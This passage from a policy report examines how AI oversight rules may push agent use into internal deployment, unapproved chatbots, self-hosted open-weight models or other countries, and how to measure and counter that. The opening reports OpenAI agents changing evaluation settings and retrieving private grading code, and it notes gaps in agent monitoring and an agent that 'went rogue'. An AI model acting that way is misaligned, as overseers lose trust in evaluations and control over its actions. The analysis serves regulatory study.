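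In an account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), OpenAI said that on 19 July five agents also ran commands on its own research computers, building on other agents' work. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reported gaps in the system OpenAI had used to watch its internal agents.

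These events show that agents can harm outsiders before a company releases them, so a law that applies only on release may take effect too late to prevent the harm. But they are not evidence that regulation pushed the agents into internal use, because developers test models before release whether or not an oversight rule exists, and there is no sign that OpenAI ran these agents internally to avoid one.

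### Telling displacement from ordinary internal use

Even without regulation, AI developers have strong reasons to use their best models internally. The models speed up research, and a company can give its own staff more access than it would give customers. But keeping a model internal permanently would mean giving up sales that would usually be worth far more than the cost of compliance. A rule that applies on release is therefore more likely to delay a launch than to prevent it.

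Release delays are one source of evidence, but they need to be compared with the delays that would have occurred without the rules. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. That release came more than a year before the AI Act became law, so much of the delay would probably have occurred anyway. He also cites a METR estimate that in February and March 2026 developers' internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones. The six-month figure describes one model and the two-month figure is an average across companies, so they do not show that delays are getting shorter. Delays that grew only for models covered by a new rule, and only after it took effect, would be better evidence of displacement.

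The share of computing power that a company uses internally could also help. In this invented example, a rule makes it more expensive to offer agents to customers:

| | Computing for customers' agents | Computing for internal agents | Internal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| One year later, without the rule | 90 | 70 | 44% |
| One year later, with the rule | 80 | 73 | 48% |

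Internal computing rises by 33 units, but 30 of those would have occurred even without the rule. The rule cuts customers' use by 10 units and raises internal use by 3, so the leakage rate is 30%.

The middle row is the hardest to estimate because there are few frontier developers and most of them operate in the same markets. Computing power is an imperfect measure of unsupervised autonomy, since one long research task may use more of it than thousands of routine decisions, and a person may have checked the result. The analyst would also need to know how many actions the agents took and what share a person reviewed.

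The timing of changes around legal deadlines can help separate the causes. High-risk systems already in service before 2 December 2027 can escape Article 14 until their design changes significantly. A rush to deploy such agents in November 2027 would therefore suggest that firms wanted the exemption. Displacement would be more plausible if a developer cancelled a public launch just after a deadline and gave the same agent to hundreds of its own staff. The developer's internal documents might show whether the rule or something else, such as a security problem, led to the decision.

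Little of this information is public. California and New York could ask developers to add the number of agent actions, the share of those actions reviewed, and the computing power used to their quarterly summaries. This reporting would need to begin before a new oversight rule takes effect to provide earlier figures for comparison.

### Staff who use unapproved agents

Activity can also move within an ordinary firm without its managers deciding to move it. Suppose Larkfield complies with an oversight rule by making recruiters wait for a trained reviewer to check the approved agent's rankings. A recruiter facing a deadline might upload 300 applications to a chatbot through a personal account, ask for the best ten and reject the rest unread. Larkfield's records would show that the approved agent complied with the rule and that staff used it less often.

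The best available survey evidence suggests that many employees break company policy on AI. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues from the University of Melbourne worked with the accounting firm KPMG to survey more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Almost half of the employees who used AI at work admitted using it in ways that broke their employer's policies, such as by uploading company information to public tools.

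The survey does not estimate displacement, because it asked about AI tools in general at a time when few employees used agents. Using a banned chatbot broke the rules whether an employee had it polish one email or reject applicants. The survey also does not show how many employees would have followed the policy if their employer had offered a good approved tool. People may also underreport misconduct, even in an anonymous survey.

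Moving to a personal account does not necessarily exempt the work from the law. The recruiter is still using AI professionally, and may have turned a general chatbot into a high-risk system by using it to rank applicants. Larkfield could argue that it was not the deployer, because the Act defines a deployer as someone who uses a system "under its authority" and Larkfield had forbidden this use. That argument would be weaker if managers knew about the practice and set targets that nobody could meet without it.

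If the Act still applies, this is evasion within the Act's scope. Suppose unreviewed decisions by Larkfield's approved agent fall from 1,000 to 200 a day, while those that staff make with unapproved tools rise from 20 to 100. The total then falls by 720 a day, not the 800 recorded for the approved agent alone. The decisions made with unapproved tools may also be more dangerous, because the firm has no logs of them and cannot stop the tools.

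To measure this, a firm could introduce the restriction in some offices a few months before others and compare them. An anonymous survey in both groups should ask about specific conduct, such as "In the past week, did you use an AI tool that the company has not approved to rank or reject an applicant?" The firm can check the answers against network records, although these will miss tools that staff use on their own phones or computers. If unapproved use rises only in the offices with the restriction, the firm could try faster reviews there before adding more prohibitions.

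## Checking for moves to self-hosted open-weight agents

An employee who uses an unapproved chatbot still depends on the company that runs it, which could close the account. A firm can avoid this dependence by downloading the trained parameters, or "weights", of an open-weight model and running the agent itself.

A self-hosted agent has three parts. The model decides what to do. A program called a harness passes it the user's instructions, lets it use tools such as a browser or an email account, and feeds the results back for the next step. The hardware is a computer with chips powerful enough to run the model. The parts often come from different suppliers, none of whom needs to know what the agent is doing.

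### Who can still see or stop the agent

When a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic serves a model over the internet, every request passes through computers it controls, so it can refuse a request, look for patterns of misuse, suspend an account, or fix a fault for all its customers at once. It can do none of this for a model that a customer has downloaded, and it cannot recall the copies. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the release of a dangerous model's weights as a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

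Firms can remove outsiders to different degrees:

| Arrangement | Outsiders who could notice a problem or stop the agent |
|---|---|
| Agent bought as a service from the model's developer | The developer |
| Harness on the firm's own computer, using a developer's model over the internet | The developer, which sees only the requests to the model |
| Open-weight model run by a hosting company | The hosting company |
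| Open-weight model on chips rented from a cloud provider | The cloud provider, which can switch off the machine but normally does not see the model's work |
| Open-weight model on the firm's own chips | Only the services the agent uses, such as a bank or an email provider |

A developer monitors for misuse such as fraud or hacking, which is different from the human oversight in Article 14 of the AI Act. Its monitoring would not reveal that nobody at Marlow had read the rejected applications. When an agent like Marlow's is self-hosted, the main loss is the records that an inspector could have requested from another company.

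### What the AI Act exempts

The Act has exemptions for open-source AI, which Yew and colleagues trace to the legislators' wish to encourage innovation. Under Article 2(12), the Act does not apply to AI systems released under free and open-source licences, but there are three exceptions. The Act still applies if:

- someone places the system on the market or puts it into service as a high-risk system
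- the system falls under Article 5, which prohibits practices such as social scoring
- the system falls under Article 50, which requires, for example, that people know when they are dealing with a machine.

An agent that ranks job applicants is therefore high-risk even if all its software is free. If Marlow builds one from a downloaded model and a free harness, it becomes both provider and deployer, as Larkfield did with its own agent. Marlow might also get less help with its duties. Suppliers of components for a high-risk system must normally share technical information with its provider, but Article 25 exempts those who publish free and open-source tools other than general-purpose models. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that so many parties already share responsibility for an agent that disclosure duties do not solve the problem.

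Article 53(2) separately exempts developers of open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. Those duties do not require anyone to supervise Marlow's agent, so the exemption has little direct effect on whether agents run unsupervised.

People who use AI for a purely personal, non-professional activity have no duties as deployers. Someone whose agent sorts the family's email need not supervise it, but a self-employed recruiter whose agent screens applicants must supervise it, even when working from home. A parent whose agent chooses a babysitter is a harder case, because recruitment is on the high-risk list but the purpose is personal.

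Personal agents can still harm other people. OpenClaw is a free harness that spread widely in 2026. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026) says one user reported that an OpenClaw agent "went rogue" and sent hundreds of messages after gaining access to iMessage. When an individual runs free software like this for private purposes, the Act will often leave nobody with a duty to oversee it. The law still applies to businesses with high-risk agents, where the difficulty is detecting breaches and enforcing the duties.

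### How far behind open-weight models are

In the exit condition, W is the loss from worse tools or support. When a firm self-hosts, part of that loss is the quality gap between the best model it can download and the best it can buy as a service.

At the start of December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released on 4 November. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score on a general index. Kimi scored 337, which a closed model first reached when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, 64 days before Kimi's weights came out. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

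Other measures show longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best open-weight models were four months behind closed ones on average between January and May 2026. The lag rises to six months if an open model must score strictly higher than a closed one, not just statistically level with it, to count as having caught up. More recent comparisons of single skills in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* show open-weight models 6–7 months behind in cybersecurity in October, and about seven months behind in a September test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs.

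Public tests may overstate how capable open-weight models are, because developers can tune their models to do well on them. *How far behind are open models?*, which used 17 sets of tests, estimated that open models lag closed ones by 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones. Epoch AI says its own estimate of the lag may be too low for the same reason, and also because closed developers do not always release their best models. The second reason matters less for W, since a firm deciding whether to self-host could not have bought unreleased models.

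Rankings based on agents' work are more relevant to Marlow than general indexes. One such ranking, Agent Arena, uses signals from real users' sessions with agents, such as complaints, corrections and failed commands. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT Home, reports that Kimi came first among open-weight models and 13th overall, based on more than 17,500 sessions.

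A reasonable estimate of the lag in December 2026 is therefore three to ten months, depending on the task. For work that the best models could already do well in early 2026, quality may drop little or not at all.

### Why a shorter lag makes leaving cheaper

A four-month lag corresponded to 8 points on Epoch AI's index, or about 2 points a month. At that pace, a two-month lag would leave a gap of 4 points, so a firm that switched to an open-weight model would give up less capability. If closed models improved twice as fast, however, a four-month lag would mean a gap of 16 points.

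It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. Epoch AI's average of four months was slightly longer than the three it had found for January 2023 to October 2025. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. But in tests of cyber skills, Britain's AISI found that the lag had fallen from 6–10 months to 4–7, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

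For many routine jobs, whether an open-weight model is good enough matters more than whether its lag behind closed models is growing or shrinking. A downloadable model that can screen job applications adequately can still do so after closed models improve. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, describes "incredible cost-reductions" once an open model can do a given task, although many people still pay for the most capable closed ones. With a shorter lag, open models become good enough for each task sooner. After that, self-hosting remains a cheap way to avoid oversight for that task, even if the lag grows again.

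### What self-hosting would cost Larkfield

Kimi has 2.8 trillion parameters. 问舟 puts the weights at about 5.6 terabytes in a standard format and 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed, far too large for a single consumer graphics card. Suppose Larkfield rents eight large AI chips, just enough to hold the compressed model, at €4 an hour each. Running them all year costs €280,000. An engineer costs €100,000 and the model's extra mistakes cost €40,000, but Larkfield saves €70,000 in fees to its old supplier. W is then €350,000 a year.

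A hosted version of the same model would be much cheaper. In October, Moonshot charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes. If each decision took 5,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, Larkfield's million decisions would cost $15,000 a year.

This difference can help an analyst work out a firm's motives. A firm of Larkfield's size probably doesn't pay for its own hardware to save money. It may want to keep applicants' personal data away from a Chinese company, which data protection law gives it good reason to do, or to prevent any outsider from having records of what the agent did. Saving money is a more plausible motive for a firm that keeps its chips busy all day or can manage with a much smaller model. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough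 for consumer hardware matched the best models' performance within a year or less.

Larkfield's legal duties would be the same after the move. It could save the cost of compliance only by breaking the law, which it could also do with a hosted model. Self-hosting changes p, the chance of being caught. Larkfield's expected penalty was at most €60,000 a year, so even perfect concealment would not justify spending €350,000. For the multinational with a turnover of €2 billion, reducing p from 5% to 1% would cut the expected penalty by up to €2.4 million. But a large firm also has more employees who might report it.

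The result changes if companies serving AI models have to cut off any recruiter that cannot prove it is reviewing the agent's decisions. Larkfield could then no longer ignore the full-review rule while using a hosted model. It would have to choose between complying for €2.6 million and self-hosting for €410,000, including the expected fine. Checking only hosted agents could therefore push firms into self-hosting. Under the 2% rule, compliance costs only €150,000, so self-hosting still would not save money.

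### OpenClaw's spread

OpenClaw is the best-known case of people running their own agents. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025. Users install it on their own computers or rented servers, then direct it through messaging apps such as WhatsApp.

In mid-March 2026, OpenClaw had 85,000 active copies in China and 48,900 in the United States, according to figures from the security company SecurityScorecard cited in CFR's *China's Platform Economy Is an AI Deployment Engine*. *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (Capelouto, 2026) reported that by September the United States had more than China, but gave no new totals. Use may have fallen in China, grown in the United States, or both.

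These figures overstate how many agents no outside company could stop, because they count copies of the OpenClaw harness, and many users connected it to a company's hosted model. Someone who pays such a company by the token can lose access if it closes the account. Global Voices' *China catches 'lobster fever' as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) quotes a breakdown of the costs in China. A cloud server cost 50–200 yuan ($7–29) a month, and tokens from a cheap Chinese model cost another 30–80 yuan a month for light use, or tens or even hundreds of yuan a day for serious work.

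Chinese authorities responded in March. The Star reported that government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, had received notices warning them not to install OpenClaw on office devices. Some notices only required prior approval, while others banned certain employees from installing it on office computers, or on personal phones that used the company's network. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reported that a government cybersecurity database also published guidelines and that the central bank issued a warning about AI in finance.

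These limits were a response to security risks, since OpenClaw has wide access to private data and can communicate with outsiders. They did not require anyone to review an agent's decisions, and they left much of the economy unrestricted. At the time, private companies such as Tencent and JD.com were launching OpenClaw products, and cities including Shenzhen and Wuxi were offering subsidies to firms that built on it.

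A researcher could use this difference to look for displacement, for example by comparing state banks with private lenders before and after March and checking whether the state banks' contractors began using agents for the same work. The later cooling in China is poor evidence that the notices worked, because Capelouto attributes it largely to the difficulty of using the software and the cost of tokens.

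### Did users want to avoid oversight?

European oversight duties cannot explain much of OpenClaw's early spread, because Article 14 did not apply yet and the large numbers of users on record were in China and the United States.

People reportedly used OpenClaw for more ordinary reasons than avoiding oversight. It could clear an inbox, book a restaurant and check its user in for a flight. Many people also feared being left behind. An opinion column in the Taipei Times (2026) attributes much of the Chinese excitement to this fear, and describes how people who had charged to install OpenClaw began charging to remove it or recover files it had deleted. Users who gave up on OpenClaw because it was difficult and expensive probably hadn't adopted it to escape supervision.

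This evidence is commentary and user counts, mostly about consumers, and does not show how many businesses value having no outside monitor. A survey could ask firms that self-host whether they would switch to a European host that offered the same model at a lower price, stored their data in Europe and kept logs for inspectors. Firms that self-host for price or convenience would have good reason to accept. The survey could then ask firms that refused whether they objected to the logs or still worried about confidentiality.

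### Licences that exclude Europeans

Some developers withhold open-weight models from Europe through their licences. Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025 with a policy that denies the licence for multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to people domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. The released Llama 4 models are all multimodal, so the exclusion covers them, but Europeans may still use products that others have built with them. Tencent's community licence for several of its Hunyuan models goes further by excluding the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea, and by forbidding use of the models' output there.

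Under these terms, Larkfield could not lawfully run Llama 4 in Dublin, but its sister company in Nairobi could, which gives Larkfield another reason to move work abroad. However, if the Nairobi company used a Hunyuan model under Tencent's terms, it could not lawfully send the results to Dublin.

The exclusions reduce the lawful supply of models in Europe, but they are not evidence that any activity moved elsewhere. A European firm can choose a different open-weight model, though it would need to check the terms. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page, for example, lists a licence specific to that model. A firm can also ignore an exclusion, since a licence does not physically prevent anyone from running a copy. The exclusions also provide little evidence about the effect of oversight rules, because both companies introduced them long before Article 14 was due to apply.

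### The remaining control points

A firm that uses an open-weight model may pay a hosting company to run the model instead of running it on its own chips. A host could keep logs and ask business customers what their agents do. Cloud providers that rent out chips know less about the work but do know who is paying. The American rule on remote use of advanced chips already depends on that kind of information.

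Kimi's size helps regulators for now, because most firms would need a data centre to run it. That advantage will shrink as smaller models become good enough for more tasks.

Payment and account services can limit an agent's actions without knowing which model it uses. A bank could set a daily limit on payments that no person has confirmed, and a messaging service could have stopped the OpenClaw agent after its first 20 messages. Such limits are inexpensive and would work even if the agent ran on a computer in someone's home, but they would not affect an agent that ranks job applicants and saves the list in a file.

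There are serious objections to giving hosts and cloud providers more duties. A cloud provider might have to inspect applicants' personal data to learn whether a person had reviewed Marlow's rejections, and even then it might not find out. The cost would fall on all customers, most of whom have no high-risk agent, and small hosts would find it hardest to bear. Some customers would move to a foreign host or buy their own chips, much as some Italians seem to have turned to VPNs when their regulator blocked ChatGPT.

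Restrictions could also remove useful tools. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents broke into, used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic, calls this overstated because a criminal group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

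That dispute is about cyberattacks. A single attacker can do enormous harm, and AISI values the lag because it gives defenders time to prepare. The case for making every host check its customers is much weaker when the aim is to find the few recruiters who do not supervise their agents. Governments have not settled how to treat open models even for cyber risk. The Next Web reports that a new voluntary American framework provides for reviews of certain closed models but apparently not open ones so far.

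### How to detect the move

The best place to check for a high-risk agent is usually the firm that uses it. Deployers must keep the logs their systems generate, so an inspector can ask for them wherever the model runs. If the logs are missing or unreliable, staff records can help. Suppose Marlow received 10,000 applications last month and its recruiters spent 160 hours reading them. They could have spent three minutes each on at most 3,200 applications, so at least 6,800 received less time or none. The inspector can compare that with the amount of review the rule requires, without knowing which model Marlow used.

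To tell whether a rule is pushing a whole industry towards self-hosting, analysts need figures from before the rule takes effect. Downloads are a poor measure, because one copy of a model may run a thousand agents or none. Analysts could instead survey firms repeatedly about what share of their agents' decisions came from self-hosted models. If that share rose after December 2027 for recruitment and lending but not for similar office work outside the high-risk list, the rule would be a likely cause. An equal rise in both would more likely be due to cheaper or better models.

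## Calculating the net effect on risk and choosing a remedy

Whether an oversight rule raises or lowers total risk depends on how much harm oversight prevents, how much activity moves, and how dangerous that activity is in its new setting. A rule can therefore lower total risk even if some agents escape it, but compliance by most firms doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Deriving the test

Risk here means the expected harm per unit of agent activity. The total includes all the agent activity that a rule is meant to cover, divided into equal units, such as decisions.

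- r0 is the risk per unit without the rule.
- r1 is the risk per unit under oversight.
- r2 is the risk per unit where displaced activity ends up.
- L is the share of the activity that the rule displaces.
- a is the share that firms abandon.

The share that stays under the rule is 1 − L − a. If abandoned activity carries no risk, then:

Total risk after the rule = (1 − L − a)r1 + Lr2

Without the rule, total risk is r0. When nobody abandons anything, a is zero, and the rule lowers risk if r1 + L(r2 − r1) is less than r0. If r2 is greater than r1, this means:

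L < (r0 − r1) ÷ (r2 − r1)

The fraction divides the reduction in risk if everyone complies by the extra risk from each unit that leaves instead of complying.

Suppose r0 is 1 and oversight prevents 60% of the harm, so r1 is 0.4. Suppose also that r2 is 1.5, because displaced agents keep no logs and nobody can stop them. The break-even value of L, the share of activity that moves, is then 0.6 ÷ 1.1, or about 55%. If a third of the activity moves, total risk is ⅔ × 0.4 + ⅓ × 1.5 = 0.77. Risk falls by 23%, compared with 60% under full compliance.

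| Risk where activity moves (r2) | Break-even L | Change in risk if a third moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | Falls by 40% |
| 1.5 | 55% | Falls by 23% |
| 3 | 23% | Rises by 27% |

In the first row, an agent is as risky after moving as it was before the rule, so the rule lowers risk unless every agent moves.

Nobody has measured L for AI agents. The one third is an illustration taken from Aiyar and colleagues' study of British banks. It is probably pessimistic, because their third was a share of the lending that banks gave up. The displaced lending was only about 2–3% of the banks' total lending for each percentage point added to the capital requirement.

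*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that software companies can relocate faster than factories, so one country's safety rules may drive AI development to less cautious places, "shifting rather than reducing existential risk". By the test above, that outcome requires L to be close to 100% or r2 to be well above r0. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) is sceptical of such warnings, which OpenAI has also made, and calls the "wild west" of Chinese AI development largely a myth. If that is right, r2 is lower than many people assume. Neither work estimates L or r2 for agents.

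### Who leaves, and who is harmed

The formula assumes that displaced activity had average risk before it moved. If the third that leaves instead consists of minor decisions with half the average risk, the activity that stays has 1.25 times the average risk before oversight. If oversight still prevents 60% of the harm from the activity that stays, and moving still adds 50% to the risk of the activity that leaves, total risk falls by 42%. If the third that leaves has twice the average risk, total risk rises by 13%.

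Either pattern is plausible for agents, because low-value decisions cost the most to review relative to what they earn, and careless firms save the most by leaving. Analysts should therefore estimate L separately for high-stakes and low-stakes activity.

The result also depends on whose harm is counted. If Larkfield's displaced agents reject only applicants in Kenya, an Irish calculation that excludes those applicants would show risk falling by 73% in the main example, not 23%. A legislature may decide to protect only its own residents, but it should say so before it sees the results.

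### When oversight barely works

In the earlier Marlow example, 60 of 200 wrong rejections remained under careful review and 190 under nominal review, so r1 is 0.3 for careful review and 0.95 for nominal review. If r2 is 1.5, the rule lowers total risk only when L, the share of activity that moves, is below 58% with careful review or 9% with nominal review. If a third of the activity moved, total risk under nominal review would be 13% higher than before the rule.

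Firms may not want to find out which kind of review they have. Reed and colleagues point out that detailed monitoring produces evidence that a regulator can use against the firm, while a firm that monitors little can plausibly claim ignorance. A rule that punishes every error a firm reports may therefore make r1 harder to estimate.

A rule can also reduce safety without anyone moving to a less-regulated setting. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that makes a general AI system and a specialist that adapts it for customers. The two share the revenue. If the law sets a minimum level of safety for the specialist alone, the developer can do less safety work, knowing that the specialist must make up the difference.

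In a simple case of the model, each unit of safety brings in revenue of 2, which the companies split equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without a rule, each adds 0.5, so the product's safety is 1 and the developer earns 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If the law requires the specialist's product to reach a safety of 0.8 and the developer adds nothing, the specialist has to supply all of it. The developer then earns 0.8 instead of 0.75, and the product's safety falls from 1 to 0.8.

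This result is theoretical and uses no data on real companies. Laufer and colleagues find that suitable minimums for both companies can avoid the problem and leave both better off. Because the AI Act binds providers as well as deployers, it is less exposed to the problem than a rule that only required Larkfield to review its agent's decisions.

### Counting what abandonment loses

Abandonment increases the fall in risk that the formula gives. If firms abandon 20% of the activity in the main example and move a third, total risk falls by 31% instead of 23%. But the formula includes only harm, so it omits any benefit lost when firms abandon a useful agent.

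Let b be the benefit of a supervised unit, measured on the same scale as harm. Abandoning that unit helps only if b is less than r1. If b is 1, abandoning 20% of the activity avoids 0.08 of harm but loses 0.2 of benefit.

People also make mistakes. If Marlow's recruiters go back to reading applications themselves, and their errors carry a risk of 0.5 per unit, the 20% of work no longer done by agents still adds 0.1 to the total. Risk then falls by only 21%, less than it would have if those firms had kept their agents and supervised them.

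It can be hard to tell abandonment from displacement. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a study of why organisations drop or never start AI projects, lists unwelcome compliance duties and unclear rules among the reasons. It uses "regulatory flight" for organisations that choose not to develop a technology in stricter regions. Despite the name, these cases count as abandonment (a), not displacement (L), unless the work reappears elsewhere.

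### What a remedy can change

A remedy may reduce displacement, improve oversight, or make displaced activity safer. The figures below are invented, with r0 at 1 and no abandonment.

| Version of the rule | r1 | r2 | L | Fall in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.4 | 1.5 | One third | 23% |
| Stricter review | 0.3 | 1.5 | 45% | 16% |
| Cheaper, slightly weaker review | 0.5 | 1.5 | 10% | 40% |
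| Original review, with half the displacement prevented | 0.4 | 1.5 | One sixth | 42% |
| Original review, with basic protection where activity moves | 0.4 | 0.8 | One third | 47% |

Stricter review protects people better wherever it applies, but here it drives out enough activity to make the rule less effective overall. The last version reduces risk the most, even though it keeps no additional agents in the regulated setting.

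### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Way out it narrows | Main cost | Likely side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define duties by activity, such as rejecting applicants, whatever the product is called | Uncovered sectors and categories | Writing and updating the definitions | Harmless tools may fall under the rule |
| Trigger duties by effects on people in the territory | Other jurisdictions | Investigating firms abroad | Conflicting duties and disputes with other governments |
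| Reciprocity between regulators | Other jurisdictions that take part | Negotiation and joint inspection | Activity may move to countries that stay out |
| Duties on gatekeepers, such as cloud and payment companies | Small firms, foreign operators and some self-hosting | Checks on many harmless customers | Less privacy, and more firms buying their own chips |
| Cover internal use | Internal corporate use | Skilled inspectors with access to company secrets | Slower research, including safety research |
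| Set thresholds by risk, not headcount or revenue | Small firms | New records of what agents do | Firms may split work to stay below the line |
| Anti-circumvention clause | Artificial arrangements of any kind | Litigation over firms' motives | Uncertainty for firms that restructure for other reasons |
| Cheaper compliance | All of them, by reducing the reason to leave | Developing tools and standards | Weaker oversight if cheap review becomes nominal |

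Making compliance cheaper requires no treaty and also makes firms less likely to fake oversight. Suppose a better screen lets Larkfield's recruiters check an application properly in one minute instead of three. Full review, with documentation, would cost about €0.93 million a year instead of €2.6 million. Leaving would cost €1.7 million, so Larkfield would stay. If it had only overseas clients, leaving would cost €0.2 million, and it would still go.

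Reciprocity can reduce the risk of that overseas work. If Kenya also required full review, at the original three minutes per decision, reviewers in Nairobi would cost €0.5 million, documentation €0.1 million and the move €0.2 million. Larkfield would save €1.8 million a year by moving, but people would still review the decisions. The policy would have brought r2 down to about r1, but an analyst who counted only relocations would call it a failure.

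A reward for staying could have a similar effect to cheaper compliance. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes protecting developers from some lawsuits if they join an approved private body and follow its standards. They would lose the protection if the body found they had not complied, or if they were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection would give developers another reason to stay, but they might take less care, and people harmed by ordinary carelessness might find it harder to get compensation. The proposal is for companies that build the most powerful models, and this kind of protection would matter less to a recruiter that rarely faces lawsuits.

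Gatekeeper duties have had some success in finance. Under British rules, a financial firm that outsources important work must ensure that the supplier discloses serious problems, cooperates with the regulator and gives access to its data and premises. According to Reed and colleagues, these rules led suppliers to offer contracts written specially for financial firms. Britain can also directly regulate a supplier whose failure could threaten the financial system.

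These powers become harder to use when the supplier is foreign. Reed and colleagues warn that the supplier's government may object, and that suppliers could face contradictory duties if every country used such powers. Microsoft, a large supplier, funded their research, but the concern is reasonable for agents because national rules differ more for AI than for banking. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that cloud providers keep records and check on AI developers. It also describes international harmonisation as a key step, because customers could otherwise move their computing to countries with lower standards, but it leaves open how to persuade enough governments to take part.

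Yew and colleagues recommend clarifying that a firm cannot take an AI system outside the AI Act by adding a token reviewer or a layer of ordinary software. They also recommend using technical standards to define open-source release. Specific clauses like these are easier to apply than a general ban on arrangements designed to avoid the Act. Under a general ban, an agency that opened a Nairobi office to be near its Kenyan clients might have to prove its motive. Yew and colleagues also note that loopholes sometimes lead to useful innovation, as when a firm avoids a duty by inventing a safer product.

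The threshold for small firms could depend on the number of decisions. A threshold of 100,000 a year would cover Marlow, with 120,000, and the three-person Galway agency, with a million, but not an agency that handles 5,000 applications. Some firms would probably stop at 99,000 or divide their agents among independent contractors, so this threshold would need the same checks for clustering as one based on headcount.

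An analyst should choose among these remedies based on where activity is moving. If it is moving to a sister company abroad, extending the rules to internal use will do nothing to stop it. If the destination is not yet known, lowering compliance costs and defining duties by activity are reasonable first choices, because one government can do both on its own and neither requires guessing where activity will go.

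### Certifying whole countries

The most detailed proposal for reciprocity in AI is in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023). It would create an International AI Organization to certify countries rather than companies. To be certified, a country would need AI laws that met an agreed minimum standard and an authority able to enforce them. The organization could inspect companies for governments that lacked the staff to do so.

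Certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export specialised chips to them. Any country that wanted to sell AI products to a large market would therefore have a reason to adopt the standard.

International agreements often fail because each government would prefer others to bear the cost of punishing a violator. Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification. Enforcement would then be automatic, and governments would have to act together to prevent it. But such an agreement is harder to start, and it could collapse if one or two large markets left.

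Certification would not cover all the activity that an oversight rule might displace. If Larkfield's Nairobi company ranks applicants for Kenyan jobs and sends nothing abroad, other countries have no import to block. Kenya might still adopt the standard so that its other companies could export, and the Nairobi agent would then come under Kenyan law. But the standards Trager and colleagues sketch concern licences for advanced models, the firms that train them and large data centres. A country could meet these standards without requiring anyone to supervise a recruitment agent, so the standard would need an added duty for deployers.

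Trager and colleagues base the design partly on the bodies that set international standards for aviation, shipping and action against money laundering, and cite two results as encouraging. Civil aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944, when the aviation body was founded, to 23 in 2019, despite enormous growth in traffic. The share of countries complying with the money-laundering standards rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. Better aircraft must account for much of the fall in accidents. The money-laundering figures measure compliance, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that trends in money laundering are hard to assess.

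Pressure from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the anti-money-laundering body, also works unevenly. Angola promised reforms in October 2024, and FATF credits it with a better understanding of its risks, though it still has to improve supervision and prosecutions. Iran is on the stricter list, for which FATF asks other countries to apply extra checks and, in the worst cases, countermeasures. According to a Government of Bermuda notice (2026), Iran reported five times in 2024 and 2025 with no material change in its action plan. Countries already cut off from many markets have less to lose from such pressure.

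Later work disagrees about the main obstacle to international control of AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that proposals to govern AI through computing power are still at the conceptual or early negotiating stage, and depend on monitoring technology that is not ready. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) considers the technology a smaller problem than persuading governments and chip makers to adopt such controls. It is more hopeful about harmonising national rules, noting that companies tend to ask for common rules when national ones diverge too far, and that nearly 200 nations adopted the aviation standards. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review that cites the certification proposal, recommends a conditional treaty.

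Few countries seem close to being able to pass an inspection. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents, or for limiting what deployed systems may do. Even the EU might struggle, since IAPP's *When the framework doesn't fit* reports that only eight of its 27 member states had named a single point of contact for the AI Act.

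Certifying individual systems would be a smaller step. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) proposes extending the international networks through which countries already accept each other's product certificates. Suppliers could then avoid repeating the same tests in every market, which would lower compliance costs. A certificate could confirm that Larkfield's agent has a working stop button, but regulators would have to inspect Larkfield itself to find out whether anyone was ready to press it.

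### Data to collect before the rule starts

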